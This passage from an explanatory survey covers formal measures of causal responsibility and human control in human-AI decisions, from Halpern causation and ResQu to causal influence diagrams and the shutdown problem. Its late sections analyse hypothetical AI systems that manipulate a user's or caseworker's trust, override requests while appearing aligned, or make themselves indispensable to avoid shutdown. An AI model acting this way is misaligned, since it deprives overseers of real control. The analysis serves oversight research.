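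The usual definitions of a cause can count a person's choice as a cause of an outcome the person had no control over. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. He chooses the water, and an assassin who has been watching poisons the wine. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died.

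Triantafyllou and colleagues start instead from a smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to change. They then compare what each agent knew when it acted with what it would have known in the altered course of events. If the information is the same, the agent's action is part of the cause; otherwise, it is only part of the altered circumstances. The bodyguard's action is not part of the cause, because changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim.

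Under the original degree of responsibility, an agent can lower his score by having a backup plan. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink at his first opportunity and would have done so at his second if he had missed the first. Two of his actions must change to save the victim, so he scores 1/2, while an assassin with no backup plan scores 1. A new formula ignores extra changes that an agent's own later behaviour makes necessary, so both assassins score 1. The scores of different agents need not add up to 1.

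To see how much the definitions matter, the researchers simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes, and looked for the causes of one team's failure to win. When each player had six cards, that team's two players took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the 2015 definition misclassified two or more of the 12 actions as parts of causes rather than as circumstances. The largest total change in the two players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

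One five-card game that ended in a draw produced 19 combinations of cause and circumstances. As the researchers took more of these combinations into account, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other. Two auditors could therefore agree on every cause in a case and still name different parties as mainly responsible.

The method also assumes that the auditor knows every agent's decision rule and every chance event, and it searches all possible changes. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the search by using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising branches, but the required knowledge is harder to obtain.

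### How much of an effect passes through the human

An AI's recommendation may look decisive only because a different one would have made the human respond differently. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate this part of the effect by comparing three runs of the same case:

- In the *actual run*, everything happens as it did.
- In the *altered run*, the AI makes a different recommendation and everyone reacts to it.
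- In the *mixed run*, the AI does what it did in the actual run, but the clinician does what she would have done in the altered run.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the difference in the chance of success between the mixed run and the actual run.

They tested it on simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation, and a simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. The researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong information about how well the drugs work, so that the clinician would have reasons to override it. A "trust" setting determines how often the clinician does so.

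From 100 failed treatments at each trust setting, the researchers selected 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even at a trust setting of 0.6, nearly 40% of the alternatives to the AI's actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Attributing the full effect of those recommendations to the AI would have hidden how much depended on the clinician's response. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

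That makes it a promising way to detect rubber-stamping, but the zero effect depends on how the modeller records the person's actions. In the simulation, accepting means leaving the recommendation alone, so a clinician who always accepts takes the same action in every run. If the benefits office instead records each signature as "approve" or "refuse", a caseworker who signs everything takes different actions in the actual and altered runs, and the effect through her is 1.

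The estimates also depend on an assumption about how random events would have turned out in the altered run, and data alone cannot show whether that assumption is correct. The sepsis results changed little under five alternative assumptions. But in a separate test where the true answer was known, a wrong assumption sometimes produced large errors.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) again uses the Shapley value to divide such effects. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10. Had she given blood-pressure drugs instead, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 54.4% would have come through changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards. The Shapley value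 attributes more of the 45.6% to the AI than to the clinician.

One suggested use for this is assigning blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a patient will respond to a drug, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to her decision. Removing the part of her influence that acts through the AI leaves her with 73.5% of the blame.

Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the separately measured effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, but the formula guarantees this even when the simulation is badly specified.

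### When the machine decides whether to ask

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares can put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. They prefer to ask what would have happened if a human had decided alone. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person.

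They call an error *avoidable* if the human alone would not have made it, and assign it to the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. An error the human would have made anyway is *inevitable*. They assign it to the human if the AI asked for help, and to the AI and the designer if it did not. Asking would not have prevented an inevitable error, so blaming the AI for not asking reflects what it ought to have done rather than any causal effect of its failure to ask.

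They tested the scheme on 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weaker neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system scored 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the simulated doctor alone, on the F1 measure, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Of the combined system's 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 83 were inevitable but never reached the doctor. The remaining 2 were inevitable and did reach the doctor, so the doctor was responsible only for those.

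In a second trial, GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders. Agreement with the reference grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qi and colleagues report the shortfall of 0.522 as the system's blameworthiness. This figure does not fit their definition, which requires a comparison with human graders working alone.

The scheme suits a system that keeps most cases from the human, but it fits the benefits office badly because the caseworker sees every file. If she signs a wrongful refusal without reading the file, and would have decided correctly on her own, the rules count the error as avoidable and assign it to the model and its designers, so reading fewer files shifts more of her errors to them.

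### When nobody can abstain

All these comparisons need an alternative to what an agent did, and often the natural one is that the agent does nothing. In traffic there is no such option, because a stationary car also gets in people's way. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore measure how far one agent narrows the choices of another. They compare an agent's move with a *move de rigueur*, the move that the rules or customs of the road prescribe. The score of agent *i* towards agent *j* is

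(*n*₀ − *n*) / *n*₀,

where *n* is the number of moves *j* can make without a collision, given what *i* actually did, and *n*₀ is the number if *i* had made the prescribed move. A score of 1 means that *i* left *j* no safe move. A negative score means that *i* gave *j* more room than the norm requires.

Suppose two cars are in a lane and the norm is to stay put. The front car has six safe moves if the rear car stays put and five if the rear car advances one space, so the rear car's advance scores (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17, which makes it pushy. If the norm is instead to advance two spaces, which would leave the front car only four safe moves, the same one-space advance scores (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25, which makes it considerate.

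The measure covers a single instant, treats every possible move as equally likely and does not account for what the drivers knew. The first version also worked only on a grid. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous movement by measuring the range of safe accelerations instead of counting moves.

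Scoring agents one at a time can miss their influence when two of them block the same path, a problem the but-for test shares. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot cutting across a group of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves of another pedestrian, so each scores 0 because removing only one of them would free neither move. Scoring the two as a group counts the blocked moves. The robot's individual scores show it restricting only three pedestrians, but when groups are scored as well, it restricts all seven. The paper then ranks agents in tiers, placing those whose influence depends on another agent's action below the agent they depend on. This orders agents by influence without requiring their scores to add up to 1.

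George and colleagues designed the measure for movement, but it could also describe software that restricts a caseworker's options. Suppose her screen normally offers five: approve, refuse, approve in part, request documents or arrange an interview. If a high risk score greys out the last two, the model's score towards her is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, even if she would have refused the application anyway. But the result depends on what the office treats as normal. If its rules allow only three options for high-risk cases, the score is 0.

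## The human share of the uncertainty in outcomes

A log of a thousand decisions can show how well the model's recommendations predict the results, which no single decision can show. The caseworker seems to have added nothing of her own if the recommendations predict every result, while the results seem to be entirely her doing if the recommendations don't help predict them at all. Douer and Meyer built their Responsibility Quantification model, ResQu, on this idea. They did not use Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility because it scores one known set of actions and leaves out chance.

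### From uncertainty to a score

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. If the values of *Z* have probabilities *p*(*z*), then

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The *conditional entropy* H(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once someone knows *Y*. It is the weighted average of the entropy of *Z* at each value of *Y*, with weights given by how often each value occurs.

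The ResQu score is

H(*Z* | everything the automation did) / H(*Z*),

where *Z* is the outcome, and "everything the automation did" covers the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. For a system that only classifies cases and leaves the decision to a person, Douer and Meyer simplify this to H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*), where *Y* is the classification. A score of 0 means that the classification fixes the outcome, and a score of 1 means that the two are statistically independent.

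In the slip variant of the benefits office, 32% of applications end in refusal, so the entropy of the result is 0.904 bits. Whatever the model recommends, the caseworker departs from it 5% of the time, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty once the recommendation is known. Her score is therefore 0.286/0.904 = 0.32, which matches the 32% refusal rate only by coincidence. If she departed from 1% of the recommendations, her score would be 0.081/0.886 = 0.09.

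A caseworker who decided every application by coin toss would score 1. A caseworker who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the result.

The score also depends on how often the model recommends refusal. Suppose the manager moves the threshold so that the model marks only 1% of applications for refusal, and the caseworker still makes mistakes on 5% of files. Her score rises from 0.32 to 0.89, because most refusals are now her mistakes. The manager caused this change, but the formula counts his influence as the machine's because his threshold affects outcomes through the recommendations.

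### What an ideal operator would contribute

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or "noise", an object that only resembles a target. A human operator decides whether to engage. Douer and Meyer use *signal detection theory*, a standard account of how people and machines tell two kinds of things apart, to calculate how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute.

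In this theory, every object gives the detector a reading. The readings from targets and from noise form two overlapping bell curves. The detector's *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At a *d′* of 0 the detector cannot tell targets from noise, and at 3 it rarely confuses them.

The detector also needs a cutoff above which it calls an object a target. The best cutoff is the reading that is β times as likely to come from a target as from noise, where

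β = [(1 − *P*) / *P*] × [(*V*TN − *V*FP) / (*V*TP − *V*FN)].

*P* is the proportion of objects that are targets. The four values of *V* are the payoffs for leaving noise alone (TN), engaging noise (FP), engaging a target (TP) and missing a target (FN). In Douer and Meyer's example, 20% of objects are targets and the payoff fraction is 2/3, so β = 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.7.

The operator sees the machine's classification and has her own reading of a different property of the object. If the machine reports a target, *P* goes up, so she should engage on weaker evidence of her own, and if it reports noise, she should require stronger evidence. She therefore needs two cutoffs, which should be further apart the better the machine is. As the cutoffs move apart, her own reading overturns the machine's classification less often, and her score falls.

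The human's score is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, and close to 0% when it is more than triple. Her score is close to 100% when her sensitivity is more than triple the machine's. When the two are equally sensitive, she scores 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind. She can therefore score high even if her judgement is bad.

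Differences in priorities can also raise the operator's score. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, she scores under 10% if they use similar values of β. If her β is more than ten times larger or smaller than the machine's, she scores 40–50%, because the machine is classifying objects according to priorities she does not share.

Douer and Meyer also find that an operator can have the same score in the loop as on the loop, because the operator has the same information and the same choice in both designs. But the model leaves out time, and an operator on the loop may have only seconds to object. People may also treat the two roles differently. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 400 participants, who tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised automation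 that made the decisions than when it only advised them.

### When more human influence makes decisions worse

The weapon-system figures describe an ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared predictions for an ideal operator with the behaviour of 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items, each shown as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. An automated aid showed a red light for a suspected defect and a green light otherwise.

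Of every 50 items, 20 were defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. The researchers varied the overlap in lengths so that half the students had a sensitivity of 1 (weak) and half had 2.3 (strong). Each student completed 100 trials with a weak aid (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (sensitivity 2.3). The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice.

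| Student | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

As predicted, students contributed less when the aid was better and more when they were better. The large error was among weak students with a strong aid. By the model's formulas, one of these students who used the information perfectly would go against the aid about once in 60 trials. The students' two cutoffs were 2.0 standard deviations apart instead of the optimal 3.9, which implies that they went against the aid about once in ten trials.

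Those extra departures lowered the combined sensitivity of a weak student and a strong aid to 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3. With evenly placed cutoffs, these sensitivities correspond to about 84% and 87% correct. These students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute the result to overconfidence, which earlier research had also found among people who perform poorly at such tasks.

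A second experiment tested the prediction about priorities. Thirty students, all weak, used two strong aids. One aid used the β that suited the students' own payoffs. The other was set to miss very few defects, which meant showing a red light for 65% of the good items. Its red lights were correct 51% of the time and its green lights 99% of the time. The predicted scores were 12% with the matching aid and 73% with the cautious one, and the measured scores were 43% and 85%.

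The students did rely less on the aid whose priorities differed from theirs, but they reduced their reliance too much, mainly by distrusting the green light. Their combined sensitivity with the cautious aid was 1.0, no better than they could have managed alone, although 1.4 was possible.

Predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98 across the six averages from both experiments. This shows that the model ranks situations well, but a correlation can be this high even when one prediction is 12% and the corresponding measurement is 46%. The participants were also mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, which most caseworkers don't get.

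An office that set a target for the ResQu score could therefore make its decisions worse. In the agreeing variant, the model makes no errors and the caseworker scores 0. If she started making mistakes on 5% of files, her score would rise to 0.32, and all 50 of her departures from the model would be wrong decisions.

### An operator who should always agree

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the score to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor on one of the 30 containers reports "empty" when the container still holds milk.

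The operators estimated that they could judge from memory whether a container was empty with 90% accuracy. But the sensor is so reliable that after an alert there is a 99.8% chance the container is empty, even when the operator believes it still holds milk. Climbing up to check an empty container delays production and costs 750 shekels, while flushing a full one costs 5,040 shekels on average. An operator who doubts the alert therefore loses about 11 shekels on average by flushing at once and about 748 by checking first. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a score of exactly 0.

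The researchers then told five employees in different jobs about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The one who worked as an operator assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all considered him fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator checked an alert that turned out to be correct, and three of those four still held him responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal because each job had only one respondent.

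The operator's 0 and his colleagues' verdict concern different things. If he had checked the container, he would have saved the milk, so his degree of responsibility for that loss is 1. The 0 means that an operator following the best policy would add nothing to what the sensor reports. This is a reason to doubt whether the factory needs him for this task, and perhaps a reason not to blame him, but it does not show that he could not have prevented the loss.

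*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) studied this difference in viewpoint with pairs of participants, in which one did a task with an automated aid and the other watched. Both mostly agreed about how much the person doing the task had contributed. But those doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limits, while those watching gave too little weight to what the system could do.

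### Association and intervention

ResQu measures the statistical association between outcomes and the automation's output. In the simple version, the score equals 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association. The variants of the benefits office show how much the score can differ from the interventional effect. The table also includes the caseworker who never looks at the recommendation but matches it 95% of the time.

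| Variant | ResQu score | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Never looks, matches 95% | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Rubber-stamp | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agreeing | 0 | 0.00 |
| Capped, for one applicant | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Capped, for the monthly total | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

In the slip variant, the caseworker scores 0.32 because of random errors, the same as a colleague who makes every decision herself. The score depends only on the log, so it cannot distinguish these two people, nor can it distinguish the rubber-stamp variant from the agreeing one.

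The full formula can give independent judgement an even lower score, because it takes into account all the data the automation collected, not just its recommendation. Suppose the model processes the whole file, and the caseworker ignores the model but applies her own consistent rule to the same file. Anyone who knew the file and her rule could predict every decision, so no uncertainty remains and she scores 0. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their weapon example by assuming that the operator and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties, but in an office the caseworker and the model usually see the same documents.

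The word "share" is also misleading. The caseworker's decision always fixes the result, so once we know her decision, no uncertainty is left for the machine's recommendation to explain. If we reversed the roles in the formula, the machine's score would therefore be 0. In the slip variant, the remaining 0.68 is information that the recommendation and the decision have in common, and we cannot tell from the log which of them it came from.

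George and colleagues describe ResQu as measuring how much of the outcome depends on "the variability introduced by the human". They contrast it with their own measure, which treats people and machines alike. A person who decides consistently introduces little variability, so her ResQu value would be low even if a different decision would change the outcome a lot. Empowerment, another measure that uses information theory, avoids this problem because it is based on everything a person could do rather than what she usually does.

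Douer and Meyer partly answer the objection about noise by distinguishing a *theoretical* score, which assumes ideal behaviour, from a *measured* one. If the caseworker in the slip variant has no information that the model lacks, an ideal caseworker in her place would always follow the recommendation and score 0. The gap between 0 and her measured 0.32 is then a warning that no information supports her influence. In the rubber-stamp variant, the theoretical score would be higher than the measured one if the files contained useful information that the model had missed.

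An auditor could learn much more from this comparison than from either score alone. But someone first has to check a sample of cases against the right answers to measure how well the caseworker and the model each identify eligible applicants. Douer and Meyer suggest that a rough ratio of the two sensitivities is often enough. The ratio may help a designer choose between systems, but it will not show whether a particular caseworker reads her files.

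### When behaviour changes over time

The entropy formulas assume that the system is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time, and that these probabilities can be learned from a long enough record. Suppose the caseworker departs from 10% of recommendations at random in the first half of the month and from none in the second. Her departure rate for the whole month is still 5%, which gives a score of 0.32. If we score each half separately, she gets 0.51 for the first and 0 for the second.

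Douer and Meyer accept the limitation and suggest recalculating the score at different times to see whether it settles, or using only periods when behaviour was stable. They gave students practice trials in the laboratory for this reason. They also recommend testing how much the result changes under different assumptions. But an office that wants to detect a slide into rubber-stamping needs data from the period when behaviour is changing, and short periods contain few departures. At a departure rate of 1%, a week's 250 files would include only two or three.

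*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) presents a separate model, based on causation strength, for decisions made under changing conditions. In the test case, automation had a large influence on people only if it was highly sensitive, and even then it was unlikely to sway a person who was also highly sensitive. The human's responsibility was vulnerable to changes in her own abilities, such as those caused by fatigue. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". If an oversight arrangement is approved based on how staff perform when rested, they might therefore have far less influence at the end of a long shift.

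### Scoring a single past decision

The ResQu score is based on entropy, which requires a distribution of outcomes, so it cannot apply to a single event such as the rejection of one application. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events, one concerning the information behind the decision and the other concerning the choice itself.

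The information measure compares three sets of probabilities for the possible facts of the case: those based on the system's information alone (*S*), on the person's own information alone (*O*), and on both combined (*B*). The person's share is

D(*B*, *S*) / [D(*B*, *S*) + D(*B*, *O*)].

D is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no possibilities in common. For distributions *P* and *Q*, with *m* the average of *p* and *q* for each possibility,

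D(*P*, *Q*) = √[½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)].

If the person's own information changes nothing, *B* equals *S* and her share is 0.

In Douer and Meyer's worked example, an alert system reports a signal, but the operator's own reading strongly suggests there is none. The probability of a real signal is 72% based on the alert alone, 1% based on her reading alone and 8% based on both. The combined estimate is a distance of 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from hers, so her share is 79%, even though the system is generally more sensitive. She dismisses the alert, but the signal turns out to be real.

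This measure can distinguish the variant in which the caseworker rubber-stamps the recommendation from the one in which she reads the file and agrees. Suppose half of all applicants of a certain type are ineligible. For one such applicant, the model's recommendation alone implies an 80% chance of ineligibility, and independent evidence in the file alone implies 90%. Together they imply 97%. A caseworker who read the file and agreed with the model has a share of 0.65, while one who signed without reading has a share of 0. To calculate the share, the auditor has to know what the caseworker read and how strong that evidence was, and the log contains neither. Douer and Meyer note that observers usually see only a person's action, not how the person formed their beliefs, and that the measure assumes the person combined the information perfectly.

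For the choice itself, they define *reasonableness* as

e^(expected value of the chosen action) / e^(expected value of the best action).

In the alert example, a correct decision has a value of 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed signal −20. Given the 8% chance of a real signal, the expected value is 7.6 for dismissing the alert and −8.4 for accepting it. Dismissing it therefore has a reasonableness of 1, although it turned out badly, and accepting it has almost 0. By the same test, the dairy operator who flushed a full container acted reasonably.

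Douer and Meyer observe that this measure is almost always close to 0 or 1, but that depends on the units of the payoffs. Rescaling the payoffs to 1, −1 and −2 would change nothing about the decision, yet it would raise the reasonableness of accepting the alert from almost 0 to 0.20. An auditor would need a justified scale for the payoffs before using the measure to judge whether someone's mistake was understandable.

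## Control as what would happen if the human decided otherwise

A log records what the caseworker chose, but her control over a decision also depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently. A different choice might have changed nothing. Or it might have changed the outcome, but the system had already steered her away from it. AI safety researchers study both problems with causal diagrams to find out whether people could still stop an AI system that has an incentive to keep running.

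### Reading incentives off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a structural causal model in which some of the variables belong to a decision-maker. It has three kinds of node:

- *Chance nodes* are variables that the rest of the world determines.
- *Decision nodes* are the decision-maker's choices.
- *Utility nodes* are what the decision-maker tries to maximise.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable influences another. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when choosing. A decision node has no equation until someone supplies a *policy*, a rule that gives a choice for everything the decision-maker might observe. Once the policy is supplied, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work as before.

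*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to work out from a causal influence diagram alone what a system has an incentive to observe or control. The method assumes only that the system pursues its goal well.

Suppose the benefits office buys a new model that writes an explanation for each recommendation, and trains it to maximise the number of recommendations the caseworker accepts. The decision node is the message she sees. The model reads the file before writing the message, so an arrow runs from the file to the message. The message affects how much she trusts the model, her trust affects whether she accepts the recommendation, and her acceptance determines the model's reward. Her acceptance also depends on what she reads in the file herself and on her backlog, which the model can neither see nor change.

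Three concepts describe how the model's goal relates to each of these variables.

A variable has *value of control* if the system could get more utility by setting that variable directly. This requires a path of arrows on the diagram from the variable to the utility node. The concept overstates what a system will try to influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

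An *instrumental control incentive* requires that the system can actually reach the variable. Everitt and colleagues define it with a nested counterfactual. Let U(X_d) be the utility if the system made its usual decision but the variable *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a *d* for which

E[U(X_d) | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes].

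In the diagram, a path must run from the decision through *X* to the utility node. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same path must exist for a system to bring about an outcome intentionally.

A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. We can check for one by deleting the arrows in the causal diagram that bring the decision-maker useless information, then seeing whether a path still leads from the variable to the decision.

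| Variable | Response incentive possible | Value of control possible | Instrumental control incentive possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caseworker's backlog | No | Yes | No |
| Caseworker's trust in the model | No | Yes | Yes |

People usually want a system to have a response incentive for its overseer's instructions, but an instrumental control incentive on the overseer is a warning sign. In this example, the model could get more reward by influencing the caseworker's trust than by improving its recommendations.

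Changing the reward can remove the path. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The benefits office could likewise reward its model for matching the verdict of a second official who reads the file but never sees the message.

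These diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and drawing one requires knowing the causal links. They also leave out side effects. Under the new reward, the model's messages might still make the caseworker more trusting, even though this would not increase its reward.

### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use these diagrams to define what it means for a person to be able to stop a system. Their *shutdown problem* is a chain of five variables:

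system's first decision → human's request → system's second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The first decision covers everything the system does before the request, including anything that might influence the request. The request *H* is 0 if the person asks the system to stop. The second decision is how the system responds to the request. *S* is 0 if the system actually stops, along with any other programs it has started. *U* is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt define three conditions.

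*Obedience* means that the system stops whenever someone asks it to:

P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1.

The intervention matters because a system that nobody has ever asked to stop has a perfect record of compliance, even if it would not stop when asked.

*Vigilance* means that the person asks whenever stopping is better, judging by the information available to her:

if E[*U* | her information] < E[*U* with *S* set to 0 | her information], then *H* = 0.

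She may also ask when stopping isn't necessary.

*Caution* means that stopping the system does no harm on average:

E[*U* with *S* set to 0] ≥ 0.

Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the benefits office could no longer pay anyone without the model, even a vigilant manager might never switch it off.

A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. When stopping is better, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the value of stopping. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always stopped, which is at least 0 because the system is cautious.

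Shutdown instructability is a property of the system and the person together. A model that is shutdown instructable with an attentive caseworker may not be with a less attentive one, so a supplier can't certify it in advance for every office.

### The right result without control

Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it stops with probability 1 whenever stopping is better given the human's information, whether or not anyone asks it to. A practical advantage is that nobody has to supervise such a system constantly. Every shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned, but shutdown alignment is not enough for human control, because a shutdown aligned system can ignore its user completely.

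Their example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to value the conversation (*l* = 1) or to want it to end (*l* = 0). The chatbot chooses whether to manipulate her (*m* = 1) or not (*m* = 0). Carey and Everitt give these equations:

- Her request: *h* = *l* if *m* = 0, and the opposite of *l* if *m* = 1
- Whether the chat continues: *s* = whatever the chatbot decides
- Her utility: *u* = *s*(2*l* − 1)

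She gets 1 from a conversation she values, −1 from one she doesn't, and 0 if the chatbot stops.

A respectful chatbot doesn't interfere with a user's choice and does what she asks. A manipulative chatbot tricks her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks.

| What she wants | Respectful chatbot | Manipulative chatbot | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
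| To continue | She asks to continue; it continues | She asks to stop; it continues | 1 |
| To stop | She asks to stop; it stops | She asks to continue; it stops | 0 |

Both chatbots are shutdown aligned, stop at exactly the right times, and give her an average utility of 1/2. An auditor who checked only whether each conversation should have ended would find no difference between them, although one chatbot overrules every request.

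The two chatbots differ in what happens if the user changes. Suppose she stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to follow her instructions, with a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The respectful chatbot then gives her 1 every time and the manipulative one gives her −1, while stopping every conversation would give her 0 on average. Or suppose her original values stay the same but manipulation no longer works on her. The manipulative chatbot still continues when she asks to stop and stops when she asks to continue, which now gives her −1/2 on average. The respectful one still gives her 1/2.

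Carey and Everitt base their test of control, *non-obstruction*, on an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. A system is non-obstructive for a set of possible changes in a person's values and behaviour if, after each change, it gives her at least as much expected utility as shutting it down would. The manipulative chatbot fails the test for both of the changes just described.

Similar failures can affect systems designed to learn what people want. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system is uncertain whether manipulating its operator will distort the operator's reports. If it rates distortion as more likely than not, its best policy is to manipulate the operator and correct for the distortion. This gives an expected utility above 2/3 if manipulation does distort the reports and −2/3 if it doesn't. A system that follows instructions without manipulating the operator gets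 2/3 either way.

### Why non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the person remains vigilant in every circumstance in which she was vigilant before it. Without this restriction, an obedient system could count as obstructive only because the imagined change made the person stop paying attention.

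For the first half of the proof, suppose the system is obedient and ensures vigilance. Changing the person's values can't affect whether the system stops when asked, because her utility comes after shutdown in the chain. Changing how she makes requests can't affect it either, because obedience concerns a request that someone sets from outside. So the system is still obedient. Vigilance still holds by assumption, so by the earlier argument the outcome is at least as good as shutdown.

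For the converse, suppose the system sometimes fails to stop when asked, or the person sometimes fails to ask when she should. We can imagine a person for whom that failure is extremely harmful and who, if the problem is disobedience, asks the system to stop in the situation where it would ignore her. Because the failure has a nonzero probability, a large enough harm makes the system worse for her than shutdown. Carey and Everitt check that these changes to the person preserve vigilance, so the system is obstructive.

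The theorem leaves out caution, so a non-obstructive system can still make itself indispensable. The comparison is with shutting the system down now, however harmful shutdown has become.

The theorem also compares the system with shutdown, not with the best possible outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses work by Milli and colleagues showing that a system can serve an imperfectly rational person better by not always following her instructions, if it has a good model of what she wants. This is consistent with the theorem, because a caseworker who stops too many correct recommendations still leaves her office no worse off than it would be without the model. She does make the results worse than they could be, as the students did when they overruled a more accurate aid. Whether obedience is worth those worse results depends on how confident people are that the system's model of what they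 want is accurate.

Some of the downside comes from requiring the model to obey in every circumstance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires obedience only in specified circumstances. It also covers any request to stop, whether or not someone makes it by pressing a button. An office could require the model to stop at any time except halfway through a payment run, and then test obedience separately in each circumstance.

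### Telling attention from rubber-stamping

At the benefits office, "stopping" means overturning a refusal before it takes effect. The system is obedient in every variant because the caseworker's decision always determines what happens to the applicant. In the capped variant, it is obedient only with respect to that applicant, because overturning one refusal leads to another and the monthly total of refusals stays at 320.

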